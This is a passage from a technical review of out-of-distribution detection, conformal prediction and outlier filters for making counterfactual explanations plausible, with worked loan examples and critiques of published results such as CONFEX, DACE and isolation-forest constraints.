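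Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given OOD dataset from in-distribution data. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other OOD datasets, so choosing the right ones requires knowing what the OOD inputs will look like.

Some bad results come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark to a document type that was treated as unfamiliar even though the model had trained on it. Removing that type and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. But in 19 settings without this error, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the information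 is often present but detectors cannot isolate the relevant part.

### Larger models, outliers and ensembles

Larger models detect out-of-distribution images better, but only up to a point. The largest model Li and colleagues tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on 142 million images, still lost over 5 points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD because the features of some in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were indistinguishable. They estimated this loss by training a linear classifier on both kinds of image. They call the loss irreducible, although a nonlinear detector might recover some of it.

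More recent figures are much better, but they may be optimistic. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong classifier in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, and the best had an FPR@95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO, another carefully cleaned test set. They chose the best detector separately for each dataset, which requires OOD examples. The classifier had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, so its training data may have included those images.

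A harder test used 655 images that ImageNet's creators had mislabelled, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. None of the images shows anything from ImageNet's thousand classes. The best combination of classifier and detector had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Models that match images to text did far better when given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, with an average FPR@95 of 13.8%. The average was 58.6% with the best list of names that didn't require knowing the answers.

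Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of OOD examples. In Li and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos of animals and vehicles, it improved detection on most OOD datasets but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the same ten classes. They also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an explicit "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. This suggests that outliers used to train a classifier for counterfactuals would have to resemble the inputs that the counterfactual search produces.

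Li and colleagues object to ensembles on more theoretical grounds, arguing that with unlimited in-distribution data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though OOD inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian final layer trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer's OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network.

The objection assumes that enough data would determine every parameter of the model, which isn't always true. In the loan example, more applicants with equal income and savings would never determine how to weight the two, so the models would still disagree at (50, 3). The objection is strongest for models with few free parameters, such as a single layer on fixed features, and weaker when very different models fit the same data.

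### A model that does become uncertain

Gaussian processes do better far from the training data. They predict by comparing an input with every training example, using a similarity function called a kernel. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) compared a Gaussian process with Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout on two clusters of points, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from both clusters. The Bayesian network and dropout were uncertain only near the decision boundary $x=-y$, and confident in much of the empty space on either side. Making the dropout network wider or deeper didn't change this.

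The same comparison on images of zeros and ones used mixtures $t\,x^1+(1-t)\,x^0$, where $x^1$ is an image of a one and $x^0$ is an image of a zero. Values of $t$ between 0 and 1 blend the two images, and values outside that range exaggerate the differences between them. All the methods gave high uncertainty for an even blend, but only the Gaussian process did so for the exaggerated images.

Dropout flagged the digits 2 to 9, which were not in the network's training data. Their average entropy was between 0.33 and 0.50, compared with 0.04 for zeros and 0.02 for ones. Dropout therefore detected unfamiliar images from a real dataset, but it missed images made by moving too far in a direction that separates the classes, which is the kind of direction a counterfactual search also moves in.

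Liu and colleagues also proved that a Gaussian process's predicted probability approaches 0.5 as an input's similarity to every training example approaches zero. Suppose the bank used a Gaussian process that measures similarity with the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two applicants. The point (50, 3) has practically zero similarity to every training example, so a search that requires a probability of 0.99 couldn't end there. But (5, 3) has a similarity of 0.37 to the refused applicant at (4, 4), so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

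The kernel also has to measure the right kind of similarity. For the digits, the Gaussian process compared 20 features taken from a neural network, so it would treat two images with the same features as alike. Gaussian processes need the training data at prediction time and scale poorly to large datasets.

### When unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood

A detector could estimate $p(x)$ directly, without a classifier, and reject inputs with low values. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for each image. The results below are in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood.

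| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images got the higher likelihood. The difference for Glow was about 1.08 bits per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number came out around $2^{3300}$ times as likely as a typical photo of the kind Glow trained on. Two other types of generative model, including a VAE, had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed the result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

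Nalisnick and colleagues explain that house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. For a simplified version of Glow, they estimated the gap in average log-likelihood as

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are how much more the red, green and blue values vary in CIFAR-10 than in the house numbers. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the simple distribution from which the model generates images. Since squares can't be negative, the formula gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored 0.59 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. A counterfactual search that rewards likelihood under such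 a model could therefore succeed by making the image greyer instead of more realistic.

Even a perfect density model can give the highest likelihood to a point that is very unlike the data. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. This is a counterexample to the defence of density models in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), which argues that a good approximation of the true distribution would give OOD data a lower likelihood.

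Researchers have proposed several corrections. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods, and corrected the score using a measure of complexity. Another proposal tests whether an input is typical, meaning that it lies in a region with most of the probability. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property is checked. In the example above, the centre is atypical by its distance from the origin but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates.

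They also argue that $p(x)$ alone isn't enough to tell whether an input is OOD, because that also depends on how likely the input is under the OOD distribution. Suppose in-distribution values come from a normal distribution centred at 0, OOD values come from one centred at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Using the exact in-distribution density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Using the value itself, with higher values treated as more likely to be OOD, gives 0.92. The second score is better only because it uses the fact that OOD values tend to be higher.

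### Medical images with the artefact removed

In the tests so far, the OOD images differ from the training data in many ways at once. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, isolated a single difference. They trained networks on skin photos without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The OOD images were 250 skin photos with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. For each one, they made a clean version by covering the ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, which showed how it affected the prediction.

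In some cases the artefact made the network more confident. A ruler is unrelated to the skin lesion, but it may resemble a pattern that the network associates with a diagnosis. The network diagnosed some cases correctly only with the artefact present, and others only without it.

The table gives AUROCs for two tasks: detecting images with an artefact and detecting incorrect diagnoses.

| Images and network | Artefact: softmax | Artefact: Mahalanobis | Errors: softmax | Errors: Mahalanobis |
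|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding artefacts, while softmax probability was better at finding errors. Dropout and ensembles hardly improved on softmax at finding artefacts, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. The researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer of the network because earlier work had shown that such artefacts are easiest to detect there. That choice relied on knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

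Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend combining the two kinds of detector, first removing images with unusual features and then those with uncertain predictions. The remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer images with artefacts remained, but the combination discarded more images overall. Li and colleagues found that combined scores had no consistent advantage when the only goal was OOD detection. The two results are compatible because Anthony and Kamnitsas also wanted to remove errors on ordinary images.

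### Why a search finds the detector's mistakes

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) give the strongest defence of softmax confidence in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They point out that softmax confidence achieves AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 on common image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that it works because a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. Unfamiliar images tend to have few of these features, or unusual combinations of them, so the network responds weakly and its confidence falls.

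For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, they found that softmax entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.995. They also argue that two-dimensional examples are a misleading guide to images, because the easiest way to move away from the data in those examples is to magnify an input, whereas pixel values are bounded. This argument is weaker for financial data, because an applicant's income has no comparable limit.

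Pearce and colleagues limit their defence to unrelated datasets that nobody has optimised to fool the network. A counterfactual search optimises its input for the same quantity that a confidence-based detector measures, so a result with a target-class probability of 0.99 will pass any detector that accepts that confidence. If the search stops at 0.5, the detector may reject a realistic counterfactual only because it is near the decision boundary.

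A low error rate on a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will work inside a counterfactual search. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of the OOD inputs that a search can reach. On a benchmark that samples these inputs at random, its error rate will be about 1%. But a search that tries 300 of them independently and keeps the most confident has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the detector accepts. Real searches follow the gradient towards higher confidence instead of trying candidates independently, which can lead them to such inputs faster.

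One of Pearce and colleagues' experiments resembles a crude version of this search. They trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels, generated about 100 million random patterns and kept those it classified most confidently. The selected patterns contained recognisable traces of digits, which supports the idea of a filter, but they were still noise.

The counterfactual search affects feature-based detectors less directly because it doesn't optimise their scores. But the classifier computes its output from its features, so raising the target probability can also bring the features closer to those of the target class. A detector that uses early layers or a separate model should be harder to fool by accident. But if developers add its score to the search objective, the search will also favour inputs that the detector wrongly scores as in-distribution.

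## A conformal guarantee that the search itself breaks

None of the detectors in the previous section has a guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction provides one for any model and any data distribution, and *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) builds a counterfactual search around it. The guarantee applies to new inputs from the same population as the calibration data. Counterfactuals come from an optimiser instead, so *CONFEX* adapts the method.

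### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *Conformal prediction for reliable AI* (2025), a talk by one of CONFEX's developers, Paoletti explains the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on. These form the calibration set.
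2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is low when the label $y$ fits the model's prediction for $x$ and high when it doesn't. Compute it for each calibration example, using the true label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the quantile $q$. If the position is greater than $n$, $q$ is infinite.
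4. For a new input, put every label with a score of at most $q$ in the label set.

The added 1 in step 3 stands for the new input. Its true label is unknown, so the procedure treats its score as infinite, the worst case.

For neural networks, CONFEX uses the score

$$s(x,y)=\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x)-f_y(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is again the raw score for class $k$. This is negative if $y$ is the predicted class, and it falls as the network becomes more confident in $y$.

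In the loan example, the bank's model gives a score of 5 − income for "repays" and income − 5 for "defaults". Suppose the bank calibrates the model on nine past borrowers whose savings equal their income. Those with incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 defaulted, and those with incomes of 7, 8, 9 and 10 repaid. The model is wrong only about the borrower with an income of 6, whose score is 1. The other eight scores are between −5 and −1. For 90% coverage, $q$ is the score at position $\lceil0.9\times10\rceil=9$ in increasing order, which is the highest score, 1.

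| Income | Score for "repays" | Score for "defaults" | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −2 | defaults |
| 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | both |
| 7 | −2 | 2 | repays |

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. A new borrower's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it has a one in ten chance of being the highest. In the other nine cases it is at most $q$, and the label set contains the true label. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold. A poor model has a higher $q$, so its label sets contain both labels more often.

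The coverage is marginal, meaning it is an average over calibration sets and new inputs. The label sets can omit the true label far more than 10% of the time for one kind of borrower if they include it often enough for the rest.

### Accepting only points with a single label

Bilkhoo and colleagues first describe a naive remedy, which looks for the closest point whose label set contains the target class alone:

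$$\arg\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=\{y'\}.$$

Here $C(x')$ is the label set at the candidate. If it contains both labels, the model can't tell the classes apart at the chosen error rate, so excluding such candidates seems sensible.

With two classes and this score, however, the rule only raises the threshold on the model's probability. In the loan example, this takes the search further from the data. The label set contains "repays" alone when income is above 6 (a probability above 0.73), so the search from (3, 3) now stops just past (6, 3) instead of at (5, 3). On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, Bilkhoo and colleagues found that the naive version similarly ended well past the decision boundary, in an area with no data.

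The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies to new borrowers from the same population, and none of them has an income of 6 and savings of 3. The model could be wrong about everyone with those values without reducing coverage. Even if the search returned only real people, it would not pick them at random. It stops as soon as a point becomes acceptable, so it favours points just past the threshold, where the model may make more mistakes than average.

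Ideally, the label set would have 90% coverage at every individual input. For continuous inputs, this is known to be impossible with a finite calibration set and no assumptions about the distribution, unless the label sets are so large that they are uninformative.

### Quantiles from nearby data

Bilkhoo and colleagues instead use localised conformal prediction, which computes a separate quantile for each candidate from the calibration examples within a distance $h$, the bandwidth. If there are $m$ such examples, the quantile is the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$. If there are none, the quantile is infinite and the label set contains every label, so the search must move to another candidate.

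This rejects the point just past (6, 3). CONFEX measures distance by adding up the differences in each feature, and every past borrower is at least 3 away from the point. Any bandwidth below 3 therefore leaves it without neighbours.

An exact version of this search needs extra variables and constraints for every calibration example, which makes it too slow for large calibration sets. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with a faster version, CONFEX-Tree, which computes the quantiles in advance:

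1. Put all the calibration examples in one box. Split it at the midpoint of the feature with the widest range, and keep splitting the resulting boxes until the examples in each span less than $h$ in every feature. The final boxes are the leaves of a tree.
2. In each leaf, store the quantile of the scores and the centre of the area that the examples occupy.
3. For a candidate, find its leaf. If the candidate is more than $h/2$ from the centre in any feature, treat the quantile as infinite. Otherwise, use the stored quantile.

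Without the distance check in step 3, the remote point (50, 3) would get the quantile of whichever outermost leaf it fell into, just as it would get that leaf's prediction in an ordinary decision tree. For categorical features such as occupation, the method builds a separate tree for each combination of categories.

The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit fits this form because it is linear on either side of a switch, and a 0-or-1 variable can represent the switch. Similar variables select the leaf. A solver can then find the closest acceptable point or show that there is none. Gradient methods can fail to find such a point, and the Wachter search reached the target class only 29% of the time on GiveMeSomeCredit, a dataset of borrowers. Mixed-integer programs,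 however, become impractical to solve for very large models, and the networks in the experiments had only 50 hidden units.

### How many examples a leaf needs

The quantile in a leaf is finite only if its position in the sorted list is no higher than the number of calibration examples in the leaf. This takes at least 9 examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. If a leaf has fewer, the search can't return any point in it.

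This explains why some results are missing at the strictest coverage level. German Credit has 1,000 applicants, and the researchers used a fifth of them for calibration, so at most two leaves can have 99 examples. At 99% coverage with the neural network, the tree version found no counterfactual for anyone at bandwidths up to 0.6 times the median distance between data points, and first found some at 0.7. At 95% coverage it first found some at 0.2, and at 90% it already found some at 0.05.

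One result doesn't fit. On California Housing at 99% coverage, the tree version with the smallest bandwidth did return counterfactuals for the network, but the local outlier factor (LOF) classed all of them as outliers. Bilkhoo and colleagues suggest that the method may have settled on outlying calibration points, but a leaf with 99 examples is unlikely to be outlying. The network's confidence was near its maximum around these counterfactuals. Perhaps the program represented the infinite quantile by a large finite number, which an extreme enough score could exceed.

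Requiring at least nine neighbours also means that much of the protection against OOD points comes from counting nearby examples. The experiments don't test this requirement without the conformal quantile, so it is unclear how much the quantile adds.

### Closer to the data, at a greater distance

Bilkhoo and colleagues measured plausibility with the local outlier factor (LOF), fitted to the target class. A counterfactual scores +1 if LOF labels it an inlier and −1 if LOF labels it an outlier. These average scores are for California Housing with the neural network and 90% coverage.

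| Method | Distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance, no conformal constraint | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Naive conformal | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Wachter search | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | −0.61 |
| "Greedy" | 1.71 | −0.98 |

A plausibility of 0.72 means that LOF accepted 86% of the counterfactuals, compared with 69% for minimum distance. The naive constraint didn't improve plausibility. The tree version did, but its counterfactuals were about ten times as far from the original input as the minimum-distance ones.

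The comparison favours the tree version because Bilkhoo and colleagues tried nine bandwidths for this dataset and reported the one with the best plausibility, the same score they used to compare the methods. On California Housing this matters less than it might, because even the worst bandwidth scored 0.42, above the naive version but below the Wachter search.

The other advantage is a weak baseline. "Greedy" is the method of Schut and colleagues run with one network instead of an ensemble. A single network can't produce the disagreement that the method relies on, so the score of −0.98 is little evidence against the ensemble version. (ECCCo, the other conformal method in the table, adds a penalty for large label sets to a gradient search but doesn't address exchangeability.)

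Bilkhoo and colleagues report similar trends on their other two datasets, but their detailed results are less favourable. On the Adult Income census dataset, the tree version's best plausibility with the network at 90% coverage was −0.02. The Wachter search scored 0.23 and "Greedy" scored 0.11, although both often failed to reach the target class and the averages leave out those failures. The researchers built separate trees for only one of the categorical features, so people in the same leaf could differ completely in the others. On GiveMeSomeCredit with a random forest, the tree version scored 0.99, but minimum distance already scored 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

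The tree version's counterfactuals also changed less after small changes to the original input. This stability helps people whose details are slightly out of date, but it would also occur if only a few leaves were acceptable and the search chose the same ones for everyone.

### Coverage for the points a search would pick

Measuring plausibility doesn't test the guarantee itself. That test requires a counterfactual's true label, and a generated point has none. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore simulated the search using real people's data. For each test input, they found the closest other test input whose label set contained only the target class, then checked whether the target class was its true label. This simulation selects points the way a search does but never moves away from the data, so it is easier than the real task.

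The table shows the percentage of selected points whose label set was correct, for the neural network. The target is 90%.

| Dataset | Naive | Tree, bandwidth 0.05 | Tree, bandwidth 0.1 | Tree, bandwidth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 71.1 | 100 | 93.9 | 69.3 |
| German Credit | 56.3 | no point accepted | 100 | 97.5 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 86.5 | 14.0 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Adult Income | 77.0 | 75.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |

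The naive version missed the target on every dataset, which confirms that selection breaks the guarantee. The tree version met the target at small bandwidths on California Housing and German Credit. It did no better than the naive version at two of the three bandwidths on Adult Income, and much worse at all three on GiveMeSomeCredit. Each figure is an average of only two runs, which in some cases differed widely.

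The 100% on California Housing may also rest on very few records. At that bandwidth, the label sets were correct for essentially every test input, although the network misclassified about 17% of them. The misclassified inputs must therefore have received both labels, which suggests that most leaves had too few calibration examples for a finite quantile. On German Credit, Bilkhoo and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.05 for the main comparison. No test applicant had an acceptable label set at that bandwidth, so the perfect plausibility of 1.00 comes with no evidence about coverage.

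At a bandwidth of 0.2 on California Housing, the label sets were correct for 99% of all test inputs but only 69% of those selected. The tree's formal guarantee allows this gap because it applies only on average within a leaf. For new inputs from the population that fall in a given leaf, the label set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. The search, however, picks a single point in the leaf because the model predicts the target class for it.

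Suppose a leaf contains 100 borrowers, all of whom defaulted. The model predicts default for 95 of them and repayment for the other five, and its two raw scores always differ by 1. The quantile for 90% coverage is −1, so each borrower's label set contains only the predicted label. These sets are correct for 95% of the leaf, which is above the target. But a search for "repays" accepts only points like the five mistakes, so every counterfactual it returns here is wrong.

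Something similar may have happened on GiveMeSomeCredit, where borrowers with serious payment problems are rare. Most test inputs belong to the common class, so most simulated searches target the rare one. If the few points they accept are mainly false alarms, coverage among them will be very low even though the label sets are correct for almost everyone else.

### A bound on everyone except the person advised

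*From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) applies a conformal constraint to insurance, where the model predicts an amount instead of a class. The method recommends a change only if the upper end of the conformal interval for the policyholder's losses is within the target. In one flood insurance case, moving a home's contents to the upper floors lowered the predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper end of the 80% interval was 0.56, higher than the original prediction, so the apparent benefit could be due to the model's uncertainty.

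They prove that at most a share $\alpha$ of all policyholders can both satisfy the constraint and have losses above the target. They also state that this bound applies to the profiles that satisfy the constraint, not to the particular counterfactual the search returns. To approximate a guarantee for individual profiles, they use intervals that widen where the model's errors are larger.

Even for the accepted profiles as a group, the bound on the failure rate can exceed 1. If a share $p$ of policyholders satisfies the constraint, the bound for them is $\alpha/p$. At 80% confidence ($\alpha=0.2$) with $p=0.1$, the bound is 2, so all of them could fail. The constraint is also hard to satisfy. On synthetic data about drivers, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations from four counterfactual methods met it at 80% confidence.

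Another weakness of their definition of reliability is that it only limits how often a member of the population both has a profile the method can return and has losses above the target. A method that returned only profiles no policyholder has would meet the definition automatically. In the loan example, (5, 3) would count as reliable advice because no applicant has ever had those values.

### Looking for uncertainty instead of avoiding it

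*Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (Adams, Reinert and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction for the opposite purpose. It looks for counterfactuals where the recipient would be most uncertain, so as to teach them as much as possible about the classifier. For example, someone who has always been approved for £1,000 loans and is then refused £2,000 would learn little from being told that £1,000 would have been approved, and more from a counterfactual nearer £2,000.

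The method trains a second model on only the decisions that the recipient knows about. It predicts the bank's probability at other points, with a conformal interval around each prediction. Among points that the bank's classifier puts in the other class, the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{\text{width of the interval at }x'}+\lambda\,d(x,x').$$

In a test on synthetic data, Adams and colleagues added one counterfactual for each of a model's 50 training points. This raised the average precision, which summarises how well the model finds the rarer class, from 0.79 to 0.88. A model trained on 18,000 points scored 0.94. Adding four counterfactuals per point gave only 0.86, perhaps because they were too similar to one another.

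Intervals tend to be wide where data are scarce, so this search can lead to unusual inputs. On a synthetic dataset of card payments, one counterfactual changed all twelve features of a legitimate payment to make it fraudulent. It raised the amount from 39.63 to 1,635.89 and moved the merchant to Florida, with a zip code from Washington state. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee no longer holds once someone adds the counterfactual to the data. This matters less for them than for CONFEX, because they use the interval's width only to rank points and don't rely on its coverage.

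## Outlier filters on income and credit data

*CONFEX* used the local outlier factor (LOF) to score counterfactuals after the search had finished. Five years earlier, *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) had included LOF in the objective that the search minimises. DACE's approach should produce counterfactuals with low LOF scores, but other detectors may still flag them as outliers.

### LOF as part of the cost

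DACE looks for a change that flips the prediction and minimises

$$(x'-x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x'-x)+\lambda\,\text{LOF}(x'),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training data and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outlier score. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, here between the original input and the counterfactual. It makes changes that go against the correlations in the data expensive. Suppose the bank's applicants had incomes and savings with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, instead of exactly equal values. Raising income alone by 2 would then cost 21.1, while raising both by 2 would cost only 4.2.

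The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so it can miss local gaps. *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, 2022) gives an example from FICO's data on home-equity credit. An older method's counterfactual raised an applicant's external risk score from 65 to 77 and changed nothing else. Its Mahalanobis distance was only 1.35, but its LOF was 7.92 because no training examples lay nearby. DACE's counterfactual raised the score to 76 and also cut the share of trades paid in instalments from 90% to 58%. Its distance was almost the same, at 1.40, but its LOF was only 1.04. Both counterfactuals were connected to training examples, so both would have passed a path test.

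Minimising this cost exactly takes too long, so DACE uses a sum of absolute values for the distance and a single neighbour for LOF. With one neighbour, LOF is nearly the same as the distance ratio Laugel and colleagues proposed earlier to measure closeness to the data.

Kanamori compared DACE with three methods that minimise other costs, on four datasets and three types of model. DACE had the lowest average distance and the lowest average LOF in all twelve combinations. Its average LOF was 0.02 to 0.23 lower than the best competitor's. It was also much slower, taking 207 seconds on average for a random forest on the FICO data, compared with 16 to 26 seconds for the others.

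The comparison favours DACE because it scores the methods on measures similar to the two quantities that DACE minimises. DACE's experiments also computed LOF from only 20 reference examples, although the FICO dataset has about 10,000 records. Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025) used the same number in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* to match those experiments. Their faster formulation cut the average time for a random forest on the FICO data from 1,115 seconds to 243.

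DACE returned counterfactuals for only part of the test set in every setting in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022). According to *FOCUS* (2019), lowering the penalty weight $\lambda$ produces more counterfactuals. A penalty can't make a counterfactual impossible, so the solver may have run out of time on the harder cases.

### An outlier detector as a hard limit

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used an isolation forest as a hard constraint instead of a penalty. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features until each example is alone. Outliers tend to be alone after a few splits, so a short average path through the trees marks an input as unusual. They trained the forest on the target class and set a threshold that rejected 10% of the training examples.

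Without the limit, 55% of the counterfactuals on the Adult census data and none of those on a dataset of credit card defaults were plausible by this measure. With the limit, 100% were plausible on all eight datasets. The average cost rose from 0.21 to 0.40 on Adult and from 0.03 to 0.56 on the credit card data. The 100% result is weak evidence of plausibility in general, because the same detector seems to have been used both to limit the search and to assess the results. Isolation forests are still used for this purpose, for example in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026).

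### Three filters and two auditors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) tested for this by auditing the results with two detectors that were not used in the search.

The classifiers, trained on Adult and GiveMeSomeCredit, were gradient-boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, an evolutionary search varied and selected candidate changes until one raised the predicted probability of the favourable class to a set level (0.6 on Adult). The search kept demographic attributes and past history fixed. The size of a change was its total across all features, measured in standard deviations.

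Ali required the search to find a counterfactual that passed a filter, and tried three filters: an isolation forest, LOF, and a combination of both with a nearest-neighbour score. Ali used conformal calibration on held-out data to set each detector's threshold so that it rejected about 5% of ordinary inputs. The combination therefore passes about 95% of ordinary inputs if its three detectors all reject the same ones, and about 85% if they all reject different ones. This calibration doesn't limit how many OOD counterfactuals the filters let through.

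The auditors were a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. Ali calibrated both at the same 5% level. If the search only exploits weaknesses in the filters, the auditors should still flag many of its results.

In the table, "found" is the percentage of people for whom the search found a counterfactual. The last four columns give the percentage of those counterfactuals that each detector flagged.

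| Data and filter | Found | Cost | LOF | Isolation forest | SVM | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 59.7 | 2.86 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 16.3 | 6.7 |
| Adult, isolation forest | 56.5 | 2.80 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Adult, LOF | 59.4 | 2.86 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 6.2 |
| Adult, all three | 54.2 | 2.72 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Credit, none | 92.4 | 0.44 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 16.4 | 56.4 |
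| Credit, isolation forest | 33.8 | 0.69 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 3.8 | 18.0 |
| Credit, LOF | 89.2 | 0.78 | 4.1 | 83.2 | 13.6 | 50.2 |
| Credit, all three | 31.8 | 0.75 | 4.3 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 12.7 |

On the credit data, the LOF filter cut the share of counterfactuals flagged by LOF from 47.2% to 4.1%, but the isolation forest flagged as many as before, and the mixture still flagged half. The average cost nearly doubled. DACE minimises LOF instead of setting a threshold, so these results are only indirect evidence about DACE, but they show why a low LOF score isn't enough to establish plausibility.

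With all three filters, SVM flags on the credit data fell from 16.4% to 0.8% and mixture flags from 56.4% to 12.7%. But the share of people with a counterfactual also fell, from 92.4% to 31.8%, so the averages before and after filtering describe different groups of people.

### Comparing the same people

Ali therefore also compared results for people who got a counterfactual both with and without the filters. For these matched pairs in the credit data, SVM flags fell by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 15.6 in the overall averages. Mixture flags fell by 16.6 points, compared with 43.8. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from excluding people whose counterfactuals the auditors were more likely to flag. The cost increase remained in the matched pairs, at 0.30 standard deviations.

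The paper reports 540 matched pairs on the credit data, which can't be right. The experiment ran 6,160 searches across four settings, or 1,540 per setting, and 31.8% of 1,540 is only 490 people. The reported drop of 3.46 points in SVM flags doesn't fit 540 pairs either, since 18 fewer flags would be a drop of 3.33 points and 19 fewer would be 3.52. A count of 463 would fit both drops, so the error may be only in the count.

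On the Adult dataset, 597 of 1,000 people got a counterfactual without filters, and 542 got one with all three filters. For the 541 people who got one both times, filtering raised the average cost by 0.05. The average across all counterfactuals fell from 2.86 to 2.72, but this does not show that filtering made recourse easier, because the two averages cover different groups of people.

The difference comes from the 56 people who lost their counterfactuals. The reported averages imply that these counterfactuals had an average cost of about 4.7 and that the SVM had flagged about 80% of them. Removing them lowers both averages even if everyone else's counterfactuals stay the same. Among the matched pairs, the share flagged by the SVM fell by 3.0 percentage points (16 people), compared with 9.6 points in the overall averages.

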